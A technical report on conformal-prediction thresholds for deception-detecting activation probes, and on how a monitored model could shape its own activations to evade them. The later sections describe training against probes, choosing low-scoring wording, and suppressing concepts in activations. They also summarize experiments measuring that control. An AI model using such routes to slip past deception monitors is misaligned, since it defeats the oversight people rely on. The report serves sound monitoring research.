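# Conformal guarantees for activation probes when the monitored model can shape its own activations

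## How a conformal threshold turns a probe score into a guarantee

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and outputs a score for some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold on that score so that the error rate stays below a level chosen in advance. It goes back to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in 1998. Its main advantage is that the bound holds for any classifier, however poor, and for any distribution of the data. However, the cases used to set the threshold must be interchangeable with the cases that come later, in a sense defined below. This condition may not hold for a probe, because the monitored model produces the numbers that the probe reads.

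### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its stacked layers, it computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long, that encodes information about the token and its context. These vectors are called activations. Nobody designs their meaning, but simple classifiers can extract a good deal of information from them.

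The simplest such classifier is the linear probe. Write h for the activation vector at one layer and one token. The probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect labelled examples and adjust w and b until the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones low. They usually do this by logistic regression, which also squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far h lies along it. A change in h at right angles to w leaves the score where it was.

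Laboratories like probes mainly because they are cheap to run. A probe reuses activations the model computes anyway (Khatri, 2026, *Same Probe, Different Numbers*). Having a second language model read everything the first one writes can double the running cost if the second model is about as capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, some twenty thousand times as many. The system it describes, built at Anthropic, screens every exchange with a linear probe and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, these made up about 5.5% of traffic. Google has also put probes into Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes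 For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes matched monitors built from full language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Both of those systems look for misuse by the user. A deception probe applies the same technique to the model's own conduct, where activations have a second advantage over text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts to detect statements that a model makes while believing them false. In one test, they had two models with different hidden goals deny the same goal, so that the denial was true from one model and a lie from the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which denial was the lie. The probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. Their best probes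 are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, rather than single linear directions, but conformal prediction applies to both in the same way because it uses only the probe's final score.

### Why a good score is not yet an alarm

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 0.987 on a set of tests in which an agent pursues a covert side task, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On transcripts about hidden goals, they reached up to 0.997.

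AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but a monitor also needs a threshold, and it flags every case that scores at or above it. The miss rate is the probability that the monitor fails to flag a deceptive case, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest one. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. A high AUROC reveals little about the miss rate at the low false-alarm rates an operator would want. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports on a probe meant to predict whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in its input. The probe had an AUROC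 of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

So the threshold needs its own justification. Conformal prediction sets it using only the order of the scores. An engineer could instead fit a curve to the scores and read off the point below which 5% of deceptive cases should fall, but that threshold would be only as accurate as the curve is in the tail, where data are scarcest.

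### Exchangeability and the rank argument

A sequence of random cases is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same when the cases are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent. Once the ace of spades has appeared it cannot appear again, but before the deal it was as likely to come up first as tenth. Noon temperatures from March to June are not exchangeable, because the last reading is more likely than the first to be the highest.

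*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) builds the whole subject on one consequence of this definition. If n + 1 numbers are exchangeable and no two are equal, then any given one of them is equally likely to have each of the n + 1 ranks, from smallest to largest.

Now take n deceptive examples that played no part in training the probe. These form the calibration set. (A working monitor would keep honest examples in it too, but the bound on misses uses only the deceptive ones.) Run the probe on each and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Choose the error level α, say 0.05, and compute

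k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration score, and flag every new case that scores at or above it. This is split conformal prediction in the form a monitor would use. If the new deceptive case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases, its chance of going unflagged is at most α.

The proof takes a few lines:

1. The probe is by now a fixed function, applied in the same way to every case. If the n + 1 deceptive cases are exchangeable, so are their n + 1 scores.
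2. Suppose for the moment that no two scores are equal. The monitor misses the new case exactly when its score lies below the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score occupies one of the k lowest places among all n + 1.
3. Each place is equally likely, so the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1). Since k is at most α(n + 1), this is at most α.
4. Ties can only help. A new case that scores exactly at the threshold gets flagged, so equal scores can lower the miss rate but never push it above k/(n + 1).

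The formula uses n + 1 to count the new case along with the calibration cases. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 5. A threshold at the fifth smallest score misses four calibration cases, or 4%, but the true miss rate for a new case is 5/101, or 4.95%. Raising the threshold to the sixth smallest score would miss exactly 5% of the calibration cases but 5.9% of new ones.

"Split" means that the calibration examples are kept out of training. A probe tends to do better on examples it was fitted to than on new ones. If the training examples were also used to set the threshold, their scores would be too high, which would raise the threshold, and new deceptive cases would fall below it more often than α allows. Step 1 would fail because the probe would have been fitted to the other cases but not to the new one.

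Textbook conformal prediction outputs a prediction set, which contains every label the method cannot rule out. For a deception probe, the set may contain "honest", "deceptive", both or neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) attaches such sets to a probe for truthfulness. The threshold rule above applies this procedure only to the label "deceptive", and a case goes unflagged when the method rules that label out.

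The same rule is also a significance test. The p-value for a new case is the number of calibration scores no higher than its own, plus one, divided by n + 1. The null hypothesis is that the new case is deceptive in the way the calibration cases were, and the monitor lets the case through only if the p-value is at or below α. The test therefore assumes deception by default, and a case passes only if it scores lower than nearly all known deceptive cases, regardless of how closely it resembles known honest ones.

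### How many deceptive examples the bound needs

If α(n + 1) is less than 1, then k is zero and no k-th smallest score exists, so the monitor can meet the bound only by flagging every case. The guarantee is then true but vacuous. For α = 0.01 this happens whenever n is 98 or less, so a useful 1% bound on the miss rate requires at least 99 deceptive examples. With exactly 99, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score among them. A 5% bound requires at least 19 examples, and a 0.1% bound requires at least 999.

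These are minimums for a bound that holds on average over calibration sets. By luck, some sets will give a threshold that is too high and others one that is too low, so an operator who wants assurance about the one set in hand needs more data. Gao calculates that 95% confidence in a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 independent honest cases. The same formula applied to misses gives 299 deceptive cases for a 1% bound at 95% confidence, three times the minimum for the average bound.

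Ninety-nine or 299 examples is a tiny dataset by machine learning standards, but the examples are hard to collect because they must show the right sort of deception. Models rarely deceive unprompted, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, so the researchers had to create most of their examples. They appended false answers to existing conversations, instructed or pressured models to lie, had models play deception games, and wrote long transcripts of a disreputable assistant for a model to continue.

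### A running example

Suppose probe scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for honest cases and mean 4 for deceptive cases, both with standard deviation 1. The AUROC is then 0.998, about the same as the best published result on hidden goals.

With a large calibration set, a 5% miss rate puts the threshold at 4 − 1.645 = 2.355, the score below which 5% of deceptive cases fall. About 0.93% of honest cases reach that score and cause false alarms. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers the threshold to 1.674 and raises the false-alarm rate to 4.7%.

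The miss rate in every row of this table is 5%, even as the two distributions move closer together.

| Gap between the means | AUROC | Threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.355 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 1.355 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.355 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.760 | −0.645 | 74% |
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.645 | 95% |

In the last row, the probe does no better than chance, but the bound on misses still holds because the monitor flags 95% of honest and deceptive cases alike. A worse probe produces more false alarms but does not weaken the guarantee.

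Real probes perform worse than the example suggests. *AgentDecept* reports an AUROC of 0.979. If honest and deceptive scores each followed a normal distribution, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 79% of deceptive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 71% at 1%. The actual probe caught 56.8% and 18.9%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and detections per run, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some honest activity scores far higher than a normal distribution would predict. The conformal bound would still hold because it doesn't assume normal scores, but the false-alarm figures in the table would not.

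### The condition that carries the weight

The proof's only assumption, used in step 1, is that the new deceptive case is exchangeable with the old ones. In practice, this means that the same process has to generate both. The proof holds for a probe of any quality, reading any number of layers, with any distribution of scores.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. In the running example, the distance between honest and deceptive scores is about 0.95, because a score above 2 has probability 0.977 for a deceptive case and 0.023 for an honest one, and no other event has a larger difference. The guarantee depends instead on the distance between deceptive cases at calibration and deceptive cases in use, which must be zero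 for the proof as it stands to hold.

Without ties, the miss rate is exactly k/(n + 1), which is within 1/(n + 1) of the limit α. With a few hundred calibration examples, this gap is so small that even a modest drop in the scores of deceptive cases pushes the miss rate above α.

Some changes between calibration and use are harmless. Khatri varied the numerical precision and batch size at which a model runs, which alters the activations slightly. Only 0.076% of probe verdicts changed when the model read the same prompt. When the rounding differences led the model to generate different text, 12.9% of verdicts changed, but about equally in both directions. Other changes do real damage even when nobody intends it. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalized badly to long ones. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7%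 to 20.0% on the test cases.

An operator can control for some of this by calibrating on both long and short inputs, or on the same hardware that will serve users. The monitored model is harder to hold fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues took nearly all their transcripts from sources other than the models they probed. This is a sensible way to train a probe, and the results show that it transfers well. But an operator wants a guarantee about the model's own deception, and calibrating on these transcripts would support one about deceptive text that someone else wrote and the model only read.

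Calibrating on the model's own lies would extend the guarantee to them, provided the model keeps lying in the same way and with the same activations. The proof works for a probe of any quality, but it assumes that the new case comes from the same process as the calibration cases, and the model is part of that process.

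## Which errors the guarantee bounds, and for whom

A "95% guarantee" on a deception probe can mean several things, and under some of them the probe may miss every lie. The threshold rule above bounds misses because its calibration set contains only deceptive cases. Published systems often calibrate on other data, such as honest cases alone or a mix of honest and deceptive cases. The resulting bounds can all be valid but cover different errors. An operator who picks the wrong bound can miss lies even from a cooperative model, meaning one that behaves in use exactly as it did at calibration.

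### Average coverage

The textbook guarantee is that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, provided the calibration set mixes honest and deceptive cases in the proportions that occur in use. This is called marginal coverage, and the probability is an average over honest and deceptive cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate its weakness with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always contain the true label for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is still 90%.

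Deception may be much rarer than 10%. If 100 of every 10,000 exchanges are deceptive, a monitor that returns {honest} every time has 99% coverage. A 95% target allows 400 more errors, so the monitor could also return {deceptive} for 400 honest exchanges and still satisfy the guarantee. It would then miss every deceptive exchange and raise only false alarms.

No sensible probe behaves like this, but mixed calibration pushes even a good one in that direction. In the running example, suppose the gap between the means is 4 and 1% of cases are deceptive. A common method converts each score into a probability for each label and keeps the labels whose probability reaches a single cut-off. Most calibration cases are honest and easy to classify, so the cut-off for 95% coverage is about 99.7%. Few deceptive cases reach it, and the set leaves out the label "deceptive" for 72% of deceptive cases. This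 rises to 96% if only one case in 1,000 is deceptive. Nearly all the deceptive cases that lose their correct label get an empty set, so an operator who treated empty sets as alarms would catch most of them, but average coverage does not guarantee this.

The effect also appears in real data with far less imbalance. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages, about two in five of them spam, with a 5% error target. Over eight random splits of the data, the prediction sets left out the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam.

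### Coverage within each label

Vovk's remedy is to calibrate each label separately, using only the calibration cases with that label. The error bound then holds within each label, however rare it is. In the spam experiment, this brought the two error rates to 5.1% and 5.2%. The threshold rule for misses applies this procedure to the deceptive cases. Applying it to the honest cases puts a cut-off near the top of their calibration scores and bounds false alarms in the same way.

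A prediction set can always satisfy both bounds because it may contain both labels, but an alarm must either flag a case or let it through. In the running example with a gap of 2 between the means, a 5% bound on each error keeps "deceptive" in the set for scores above 0.355 and "honest" for scores below 1.645. About 31% of honest cases and 31% of deceptive ones therefore get both labels. If the monitor flags these cases, its false-alarm rate is 36%, and if it lets them through, it misses 36% of the deceptive cases.

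Even within a label, the bound is an average. If one kind of lie makes up 5% of the deceptive cases, a monitor with a 5% miss rate could miss that kind every time and catch everything else. An operator can calibrate on each kind separately and use the lowest threshold, which bounds the miss rate for every kind included in the calibration. However, each kind then needs its own 99 examples for a 1% bound, and Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100.

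This refinement can't extend to individual inputs. Vovk proved that a method with 95% coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must include each possible label with probability at least 95% at almost every input, which would make the guarantee vacuous. The result applies when no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, as one would expect of long activation vectors. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) instead bounds how coverage varies across inputs, without requiring the same level at each one.

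### The calibration set actually drawn

The bound on misses is also an average over calibration sets, while an operator keeps the threshold from a single set, possibly for months. Take the smallest set that supports a 1% bound, 99 deceptive examples with the threshold at the lowest score. Let x be some miss rate, say 3%, and consider the score below which a fraction x of all deceptive cases fall. The monitor's true miss rate exceeds x exactly when all 99 calibration scores lie above that point, which has probability

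(1 − x)^99

For x = 0.03 this is 0.049, so a monitor with a valid 1% guarantee has about a 5% chance of having a true miss rate above 3% on deceptive cases. The chance that its true miss rate is above 1% is 37%.

With n examples and a threshold of rank k, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, provided there are no ties. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general result, which requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability. Twenty rewordings of the same scenario therefore do not count as twenty examples.

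More data narrows the spread, and a lower threshold increases confidence about the particular calibration set used. The last column of this table uses an exact binomial condition from Vovk's paper.

| Deceptive examples | Threshold for a 1% miss rate on average | Miss rate exceeded in one draw out of 20 | Threshold for 95% confidence in at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 3.0% | none |
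| 499 | 5th lowest | 1.8% | 2nd lowest |
| 999 | 10th lowest | 1.6% | 5th lowest |
| 9,999 | 100th lowest | 1.2% | 84th lowest |

Lowering the threshold gives more confidence but causes more false alarms. In the running example with 999 deceptive cases, moving it from the tenth lowest score to the fifth lowest raises the false-alarm rate from about 4.7% to 7.7%.

### Accuracy when the probe commits itself

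Some systems use a probe's classification only when its confidence score is high, and otherwise defer to a slower method. Their operators want to bound the error rate among the cases the probe classifies. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that standard conformal methods can't supply this bound. Those methods require the error to move in only one direction as the cut-off gets stricter. But a stricter cut-off can remove correct classifications as well as wrong ones, so accuracy among the remaining cases may go up or down.

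Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built a system of this type. Their linear probes read a model's activations at the end of the prompt and predict what the model will do. In the main application, Llama 3.1 8B reasons in text before it answers a classification question. If the probe is confident about the answer, the system returns that answer and skips the reasoning. Across 27 datasets, this cut inference compute by 65% on average, and the largest loss of accuracy was 1.4%.

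Ashok and May present the probes as conformal and state the standard theorem, but they set the threshold differently, at the lowest confidence level at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the validation cases it commits to. The theorem does not cover this rule, and neither way of counting deferrals as prediction sets yields 90% accuracy on committed cases. On the multiple-choice datasets, the probe committed in 37% of cases on average. If a deferral counts as an empty set, coverage can't exceed 37%. If it counts as a set containing every answer, 90% coverage would permit errors in 10% of all cases, or 27% of committed cases.

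The rule also doesn't account for chance. If ten validation cases clear the cut-off and the probe classifies nine correctly, the cut-off passes, although a probe with a true accuracy of 61% would do that well one time in twenty. Searching for the lowest cut-off that passes makes this worse, because the search is more likely to select one that passed by luck. When Ashok and May used probes to predict whether a model would follow a required output format, accuracy on committed cases was as low as 84% on one dataset, below the 90% target.

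Ashok and May measured the savings directly, so none of this undoes them. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy only slightly, partly because the probe tended to err on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. On multiple-choice and sentiment datasets that the probe had not seen in training or calibration, the average saving was 81% and the average loss of accuracy was 2.3%. But these results are evidence about those datasets, and they don't prove that the 90% figure holds in general.

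A valid version, from Angelopoulos and Bates, replaces the observed error rate with the upper end of a confidence interval. It starts from the strictest cut-off and loosens it only while that upper end stays below the target, so the bound holds with a confidence level chosen in advance. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines a guarantee on accepted cases with one on coverage. For a deception monitor, though, even a valid bound of this type can hold while the probe misses every deceptive case. If 1% of cases are deceptive, a probe that always answers "honest" is right 99% of the time.

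### Calibrating on the plentiful class

Since deceptive examples are hard to collect, an operator may be tempted to calibrate on honest cases alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, do something similar for a customer-service model that should answer questions about, say, orders and returns but turn away requests for medical advice. They train a linear probe on each layer of the model and keep the layer that best separates in-scope from out-of-scope requests on development data. They then set the threshold from the scores of M in-scope requests that played no part in training. The gate rejects every request that scores above it, before the model generates any text. (SCOPE also includes a sequential test that accumulates evidence over a stream of requests.)

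This calibration bounds the probability of rejecting a legitimate request at ε + 1/(M + 1), with ε set to 0.05. It puts no bound on the share of out-of-scope requests that get through, which Li and colleagues can only measure. Their results for the logistic probe were:

| In-scope requests | Test stream | AUROC | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Translation data | 1.00 | 100% |
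| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.75 | 40% |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types of banking request | 0.45 | 4% |
| Film-review sentences | More film-review sentences | 0.50 | 6% |

The gate's rejection rate for out-of-scope requests in the fourth row was about as low as its rejection rate for legitimate ones in the fifth. In a separate comparison on the same banking dataset, it rejected 94% of out-of-scope requests. The bound on false rejections is the same in every case, so an operator can't use it to predict which result to expect. Setting a deception probe's threshold only on honest cases would likewise control its false-alarm rate without limiting its miss rate.

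Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) show in *ConformalGuard* how much such a bound can reduce detection. They calibrated three phishing detectors on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a 1% target for false positives. A fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, still caught 99.5% of the unwanted emails. GPT-4o, prompted to estimate the probability of phishing, caught 56.4%, down from 88.7% with an ordinary threshold that produced too many false positives. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the threshold had to move past a whole block of tied emails. Averaging three randomized runs produced finer scores and raised detection to 73.2%. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't extend to detection.

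### Certifying both errors, or abstaining

Learn-then-test calibration can bound several error rates at once, but it may return no threshold. For each candidate threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) takes as the null hypothesis that the threshold's true error rate exceeds the target α. The method certifies the threshold only if a test on the calibration data rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every certified threshold has an error rate of at most α.

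Suppose the target is a 5% miss rate and there are 200 deceptive examples. A threshold that misses eight of them has an observed miss rate of 4%, but a threshold with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well 33% of the time, so eight misses are too many to certify the threshold at δ = 0.1. With only four misses, that probability falls to 2.6%, which is low enough if the operator tests nothing else.

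Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. A less conservative one, fixed-sequence testing, orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. When the guarantee covers two error rates, a threshold must pass a test for each. If none passes, the method abstains.

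Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues applied this to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). Their probe reads the model's activations and raises an alarm when the robot seems about to fail. They set an upper limit on false alarms and a lower limit on early detection, the share of failures flagged before or at the moment things go wrong. They did 14 runs in simulation, each with 158 to 209 calibration episodes and a 90% confidence level.

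With a 10% ceiling on false alarms, the method certified no threshold in any run, even for the lowest detection floor tried, 10%. With a 30% ceiling, it certified a detection floor of 45% in seven runs and abstained in the other seven. These guarantees are weak, but they held in every certified run on new episodes of familiar tasks. Ordinary conformal calibration always returned a threshold but met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because a rate that averages out near its target will often exceed it in a single run.

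Bounding both errors also gives a lower limit on the probability that an alarm is genuine. If a fraction π of episodes fail, at least a share β of failures trigger an alarm, and at most a share α of successes do, then Bayes' rule gives

P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

The method certified the pair α = 20% and β = 35% in half the runs, and the limit for that pair was 71%. But more than half the robot episodes were failures, and if 1% of cases were deceptive, the same two bounds would give a limit of 1.7%.

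Podolinsky and colleagues also tested the certified thresholds on tasks absent from training and calibration. Depending on the target, the false-alarm ceiling held in 40% to 86% of certified runs and the detection floor in 57% to 90%. For ceilings of 15% and above, ordinary conformal calibration stayed within the limit in at most 21% of runs. The comparison somewhat favors learn-then-test, because it leaves out the runs where the method abstained, and several runs shared the same unseen tasks. Much of the advantage comes from a safety margin. With a 20% ceiling, the certified thresholds produced 10% false alarms on familiar tasks and 16% on unseen ones, while the ordinary thresholds produced 19% and 37%. The margin compensated for some of the change between tasks, but the 90% confidence level accounts only for random variation in the calibration sample and gives no assurance when cases come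 from a different source.

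## What it means for a model to shape its own activations

In this report, a model shapes its own activations when a change in the model, or in how it responds to its circumstances, alters the probe scores of its deceptive cases. The model needn't know that a probe exists. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) looks for something closer to deliberate control, and sets aside the trivial sense in which every language model controls its activations because its weights determine them. A conformal guarantee needs a broader definition because its bound on misses can fail whenever deceptive cases score lower in use than at calibration, whatever the cause.

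If a model shapes its activations the same way during and after calibration, the miss rate stays at its target. In the running example, with a gap of 4 between the means, the threshold for a 5% miss rate is 2.355. If something lowers the deceptive scores by one standard deviation after calibration, the miss rate rises to 26%. If the same thing had lowered them before calibration, the threshold would have been lower, and the miss rate would still be 5%, but there would be more false alarms.

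### Four routes to a lower score

The activations that a probe reads depend on three things:

h = f(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the text the probe scores, and x for everything before that text in the model's input, including instructions, earlier turns and the model's own written reasoning. Together they determine h, apart from the small rounding effects that Khatri measured, so a model can't process the same text in the same context in two different ways.

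A model with frozen weights can therefore break the guarantee only if its inputs, x, differ between calibration and use. If x comes from the same source both times and the operator correctly labels the model's lies as they arise, the deceptive cases are exchangeable, and even a thoroughly deceptive model stays within the bound. In practice, x includes real users' requests, long conversations and any feedback about the probe, and an operator can't reproduce all of these in advance.

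The table separates four routes. Intent means an aim of lowering the probe's score.

| Route | What changes | What breaks | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards a low score | The weights | The frozen model | No |
| Choosing different text | The words of the lie | The score distribution, because the lies are different texts | No, but the model needs some feedback on which texts score low |
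| Controlling activations on a fixed text | The activations for the same words | The score distribution, even for identical lies | Probably, and experiments have had to ask for it |
| Acting differently in different contexts | When and how the model lies | The match between calibration and use | No |

### Training that rewards a low score

A developer might add a deception probe's score to the training objective, hoping to make the model more honest. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then changes them in whatever way lowers the score. The model may come to lie less, or it may lie as often as before but with activations that the probe scores as honest. A reward based only on the score can be the same in both cases, and neither outcome requires any intent on the model's part. Choosing among several trained versions of a model by their probe scores has a similar but milder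 effect.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues note in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) that fine-tuning can teach a model to evade activation monitors, including monitors that weren't used in training. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise developers not to train models against such monitors, because the training may hide a capability without removing it.

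After training, the calibration scores come from the old weights, while scores for new cases come from the new weights. The proof's first step then fails even if the prompts and replies are identical. An ordinary update unrelated to the probe can cause the same failure. A new calibration set restores the bound on misses, but it won't make the probe useful again if the model's lies now produce the same scores as its honest statements. The operator can retrain the probe too, but this may start a cycle in which the model and the probe keep adapting to each other.

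### Choosing different text

A model can tell the same lie in many ways, and each wording produces its own activations, so some wordings will score lower on the probe than others. In Khatri's tests, accidental changes of wording moved probe verdicts about equally in both directions, but a model that had learned which wordings score low would move the verdicts in one direction, toward lower scores.

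In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues reported that language models could control their own activations. They showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's activations, and asked for a new sentence with a particular label. The activations moved in the requested direction. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model could have done this by working out what the sentences with that label had in common and writing another like them.

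They checked a companion experiment in which models had to predict such labels. When they shuffled the training labels, so that the probe's direction no longer corresponded to any meaning in the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In a second version, where the labels came from the main directions of variation in the activations, simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models.

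Baldelli and colleagues separated the two explanations by having one model write the text and measuring another model's activations. At each turn, a "writer" produced a sentence, a "subject" processed it, and the writer saw a score computed from the subject's activations. The writer's task was to raise or lower that score. Each of five open-weight models served as writer for every model in the set, including itself.

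The scores came from 42 readouts. Six were ordinary probes for sentiment, morality or truthfulness. The others measured arbitrary directions or the geometry of the activations. Baldelli and colleagues designed these to be hard to guess from the text. They scaled each readout so that 100 points separated the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences. To remove changes that had nothing to do with feedback, they compared every session with one that displayed random scores.

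After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own readouts by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models had moved theirs by no more than one point. But the two successful models moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on its own activations than its general skill as a writer predicted. At least part of the effect therefore came from learning which sentences score well, which another model can do too.

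An effect of 24 points would matter for monitoring. If a readout follows a normal distribution, 100 points span 4.65 standard deviations, so 24 points are about 1.1 standard deviations. In the running example, lowering the deceptive scores by that much would raise the miss rate from 5% to 30%. The comparison is rough, because most of the readouts measured nothing like deception, and the writers could say whatever they liked, while a model telling a particular lie has less freedom in its choice of words.

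Learning of this kind also requires feedback. An operator can prevent it within a conversation by never showing the model its scores or any consequence of them. But training can supply the same feedback, and the model then carries what it learned into every conversation.

### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

Researchers have to keep the text the same to test whether a model can control the activations themselves. Lindsey asked Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.1, to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To find the direction that represents a word, Lindsey took the activations just before the model answers a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence lined up with that direction.

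Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising Opus 4.1 a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as instructing it directly. Mentioning the word in a positive or negative phrase had little or no effect, so the result depended on what the prompt asked for. In the newer models, the added representation faded by the last layer, where it could no longer influence the output. Lindsey cautions that the mechanism may be the one a model uses to prepare to speak about a word, and that it may not require awareness of internal states.

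Kowalski and colleagues extended the test to 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters, using 50 sentences and 10 concepts such as bread and volcanoes. They measured the projection of the activations onto the concept's direction, which is the calculation a linear probe performs. For most measures, they expressed the result as

d′ = (mean with the instruction − mean without it) / standard deviation without it

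so a d′ of 1 means that the instruction moved the reading by one standard deviation.

They combined six measures into a control score. The measures cover raising a concept, suppressing it below its normal level, setting its strength on a four-step scale, placing it in one part of the sentence, sustaining it across all types of word, and confining it to a chosen layer. Each becomes a number p, which is 0.5 for no control and 1 for full control, and the score is

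S = 2(p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆)^(1/6) − 1

The scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. This selection includes the overall score and three of the measures. Suppression counts as positive when the concept falls below its normal level.

| Model | Control score | Raising a concept (d′) | Suppressing it (d′) | Targeting a layer (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 13.96 | 0.43 | 0.027 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.351 | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.034 |
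| GLM 5.2 744B | 0.271 | 7.11 | −0.13 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.249 | 1.38 | 1.45 | −0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.059 | 0.74 | 0.28 | −0.007 |

The score has no clear link to model size. One of the smaller models scored highest, and newer models in most families scored lower than older ones. No model could target a particular layer. The largest effect was 0.054 standard deviations, while Kowalski and colleagues count 5 as full control.

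A high overall score mostly indicates that a model can add a concept. A model with full marks on four measures and no control over suppression or layers would score 0.587, not far above Llama 3.1 8B's score. Suppression matters most for escaping a probe, and it had no significant correlation with any other measure. Gemma 4 31B had the strongest suppression but ranked 21st of the 25 models overall. A developer who wants to know whether a model could hide from a probe should look at suppression separately.

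Most models could put the four strengths on the scale in roughly the right order, and several did so almost perfectly. A model with this ability could in principle hold a signal just below the level that triggers an alarm, as Kowalski and colleagues point out, but it would need to know where that level is.

Models kept some of this control while doing harder work. Gemma 3 27B was asked to think about a concept while factoring polynomials. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, but the concept stayed elevated in its activations on all but the hardest, where the result was inconclusive. Thinking about the concept did not measurably reduce accuracy.

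The ability seems to arise during ordinary training, although nothing in that training rewarded control of activations. Kowalski and colleagues tested versions of two Olmo models saved at different stages of training. The score was between about 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. It reached 0.38 by the end of pre-training and 0.40 to 0.42 after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The last increase is too small to mean much, since the uncertainty intervals for the finished models are about 0.1 or more wide. The earlier increase is larger, but some of it may reflect a growing ability to follow instructions of any kind.

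### Learning from a score

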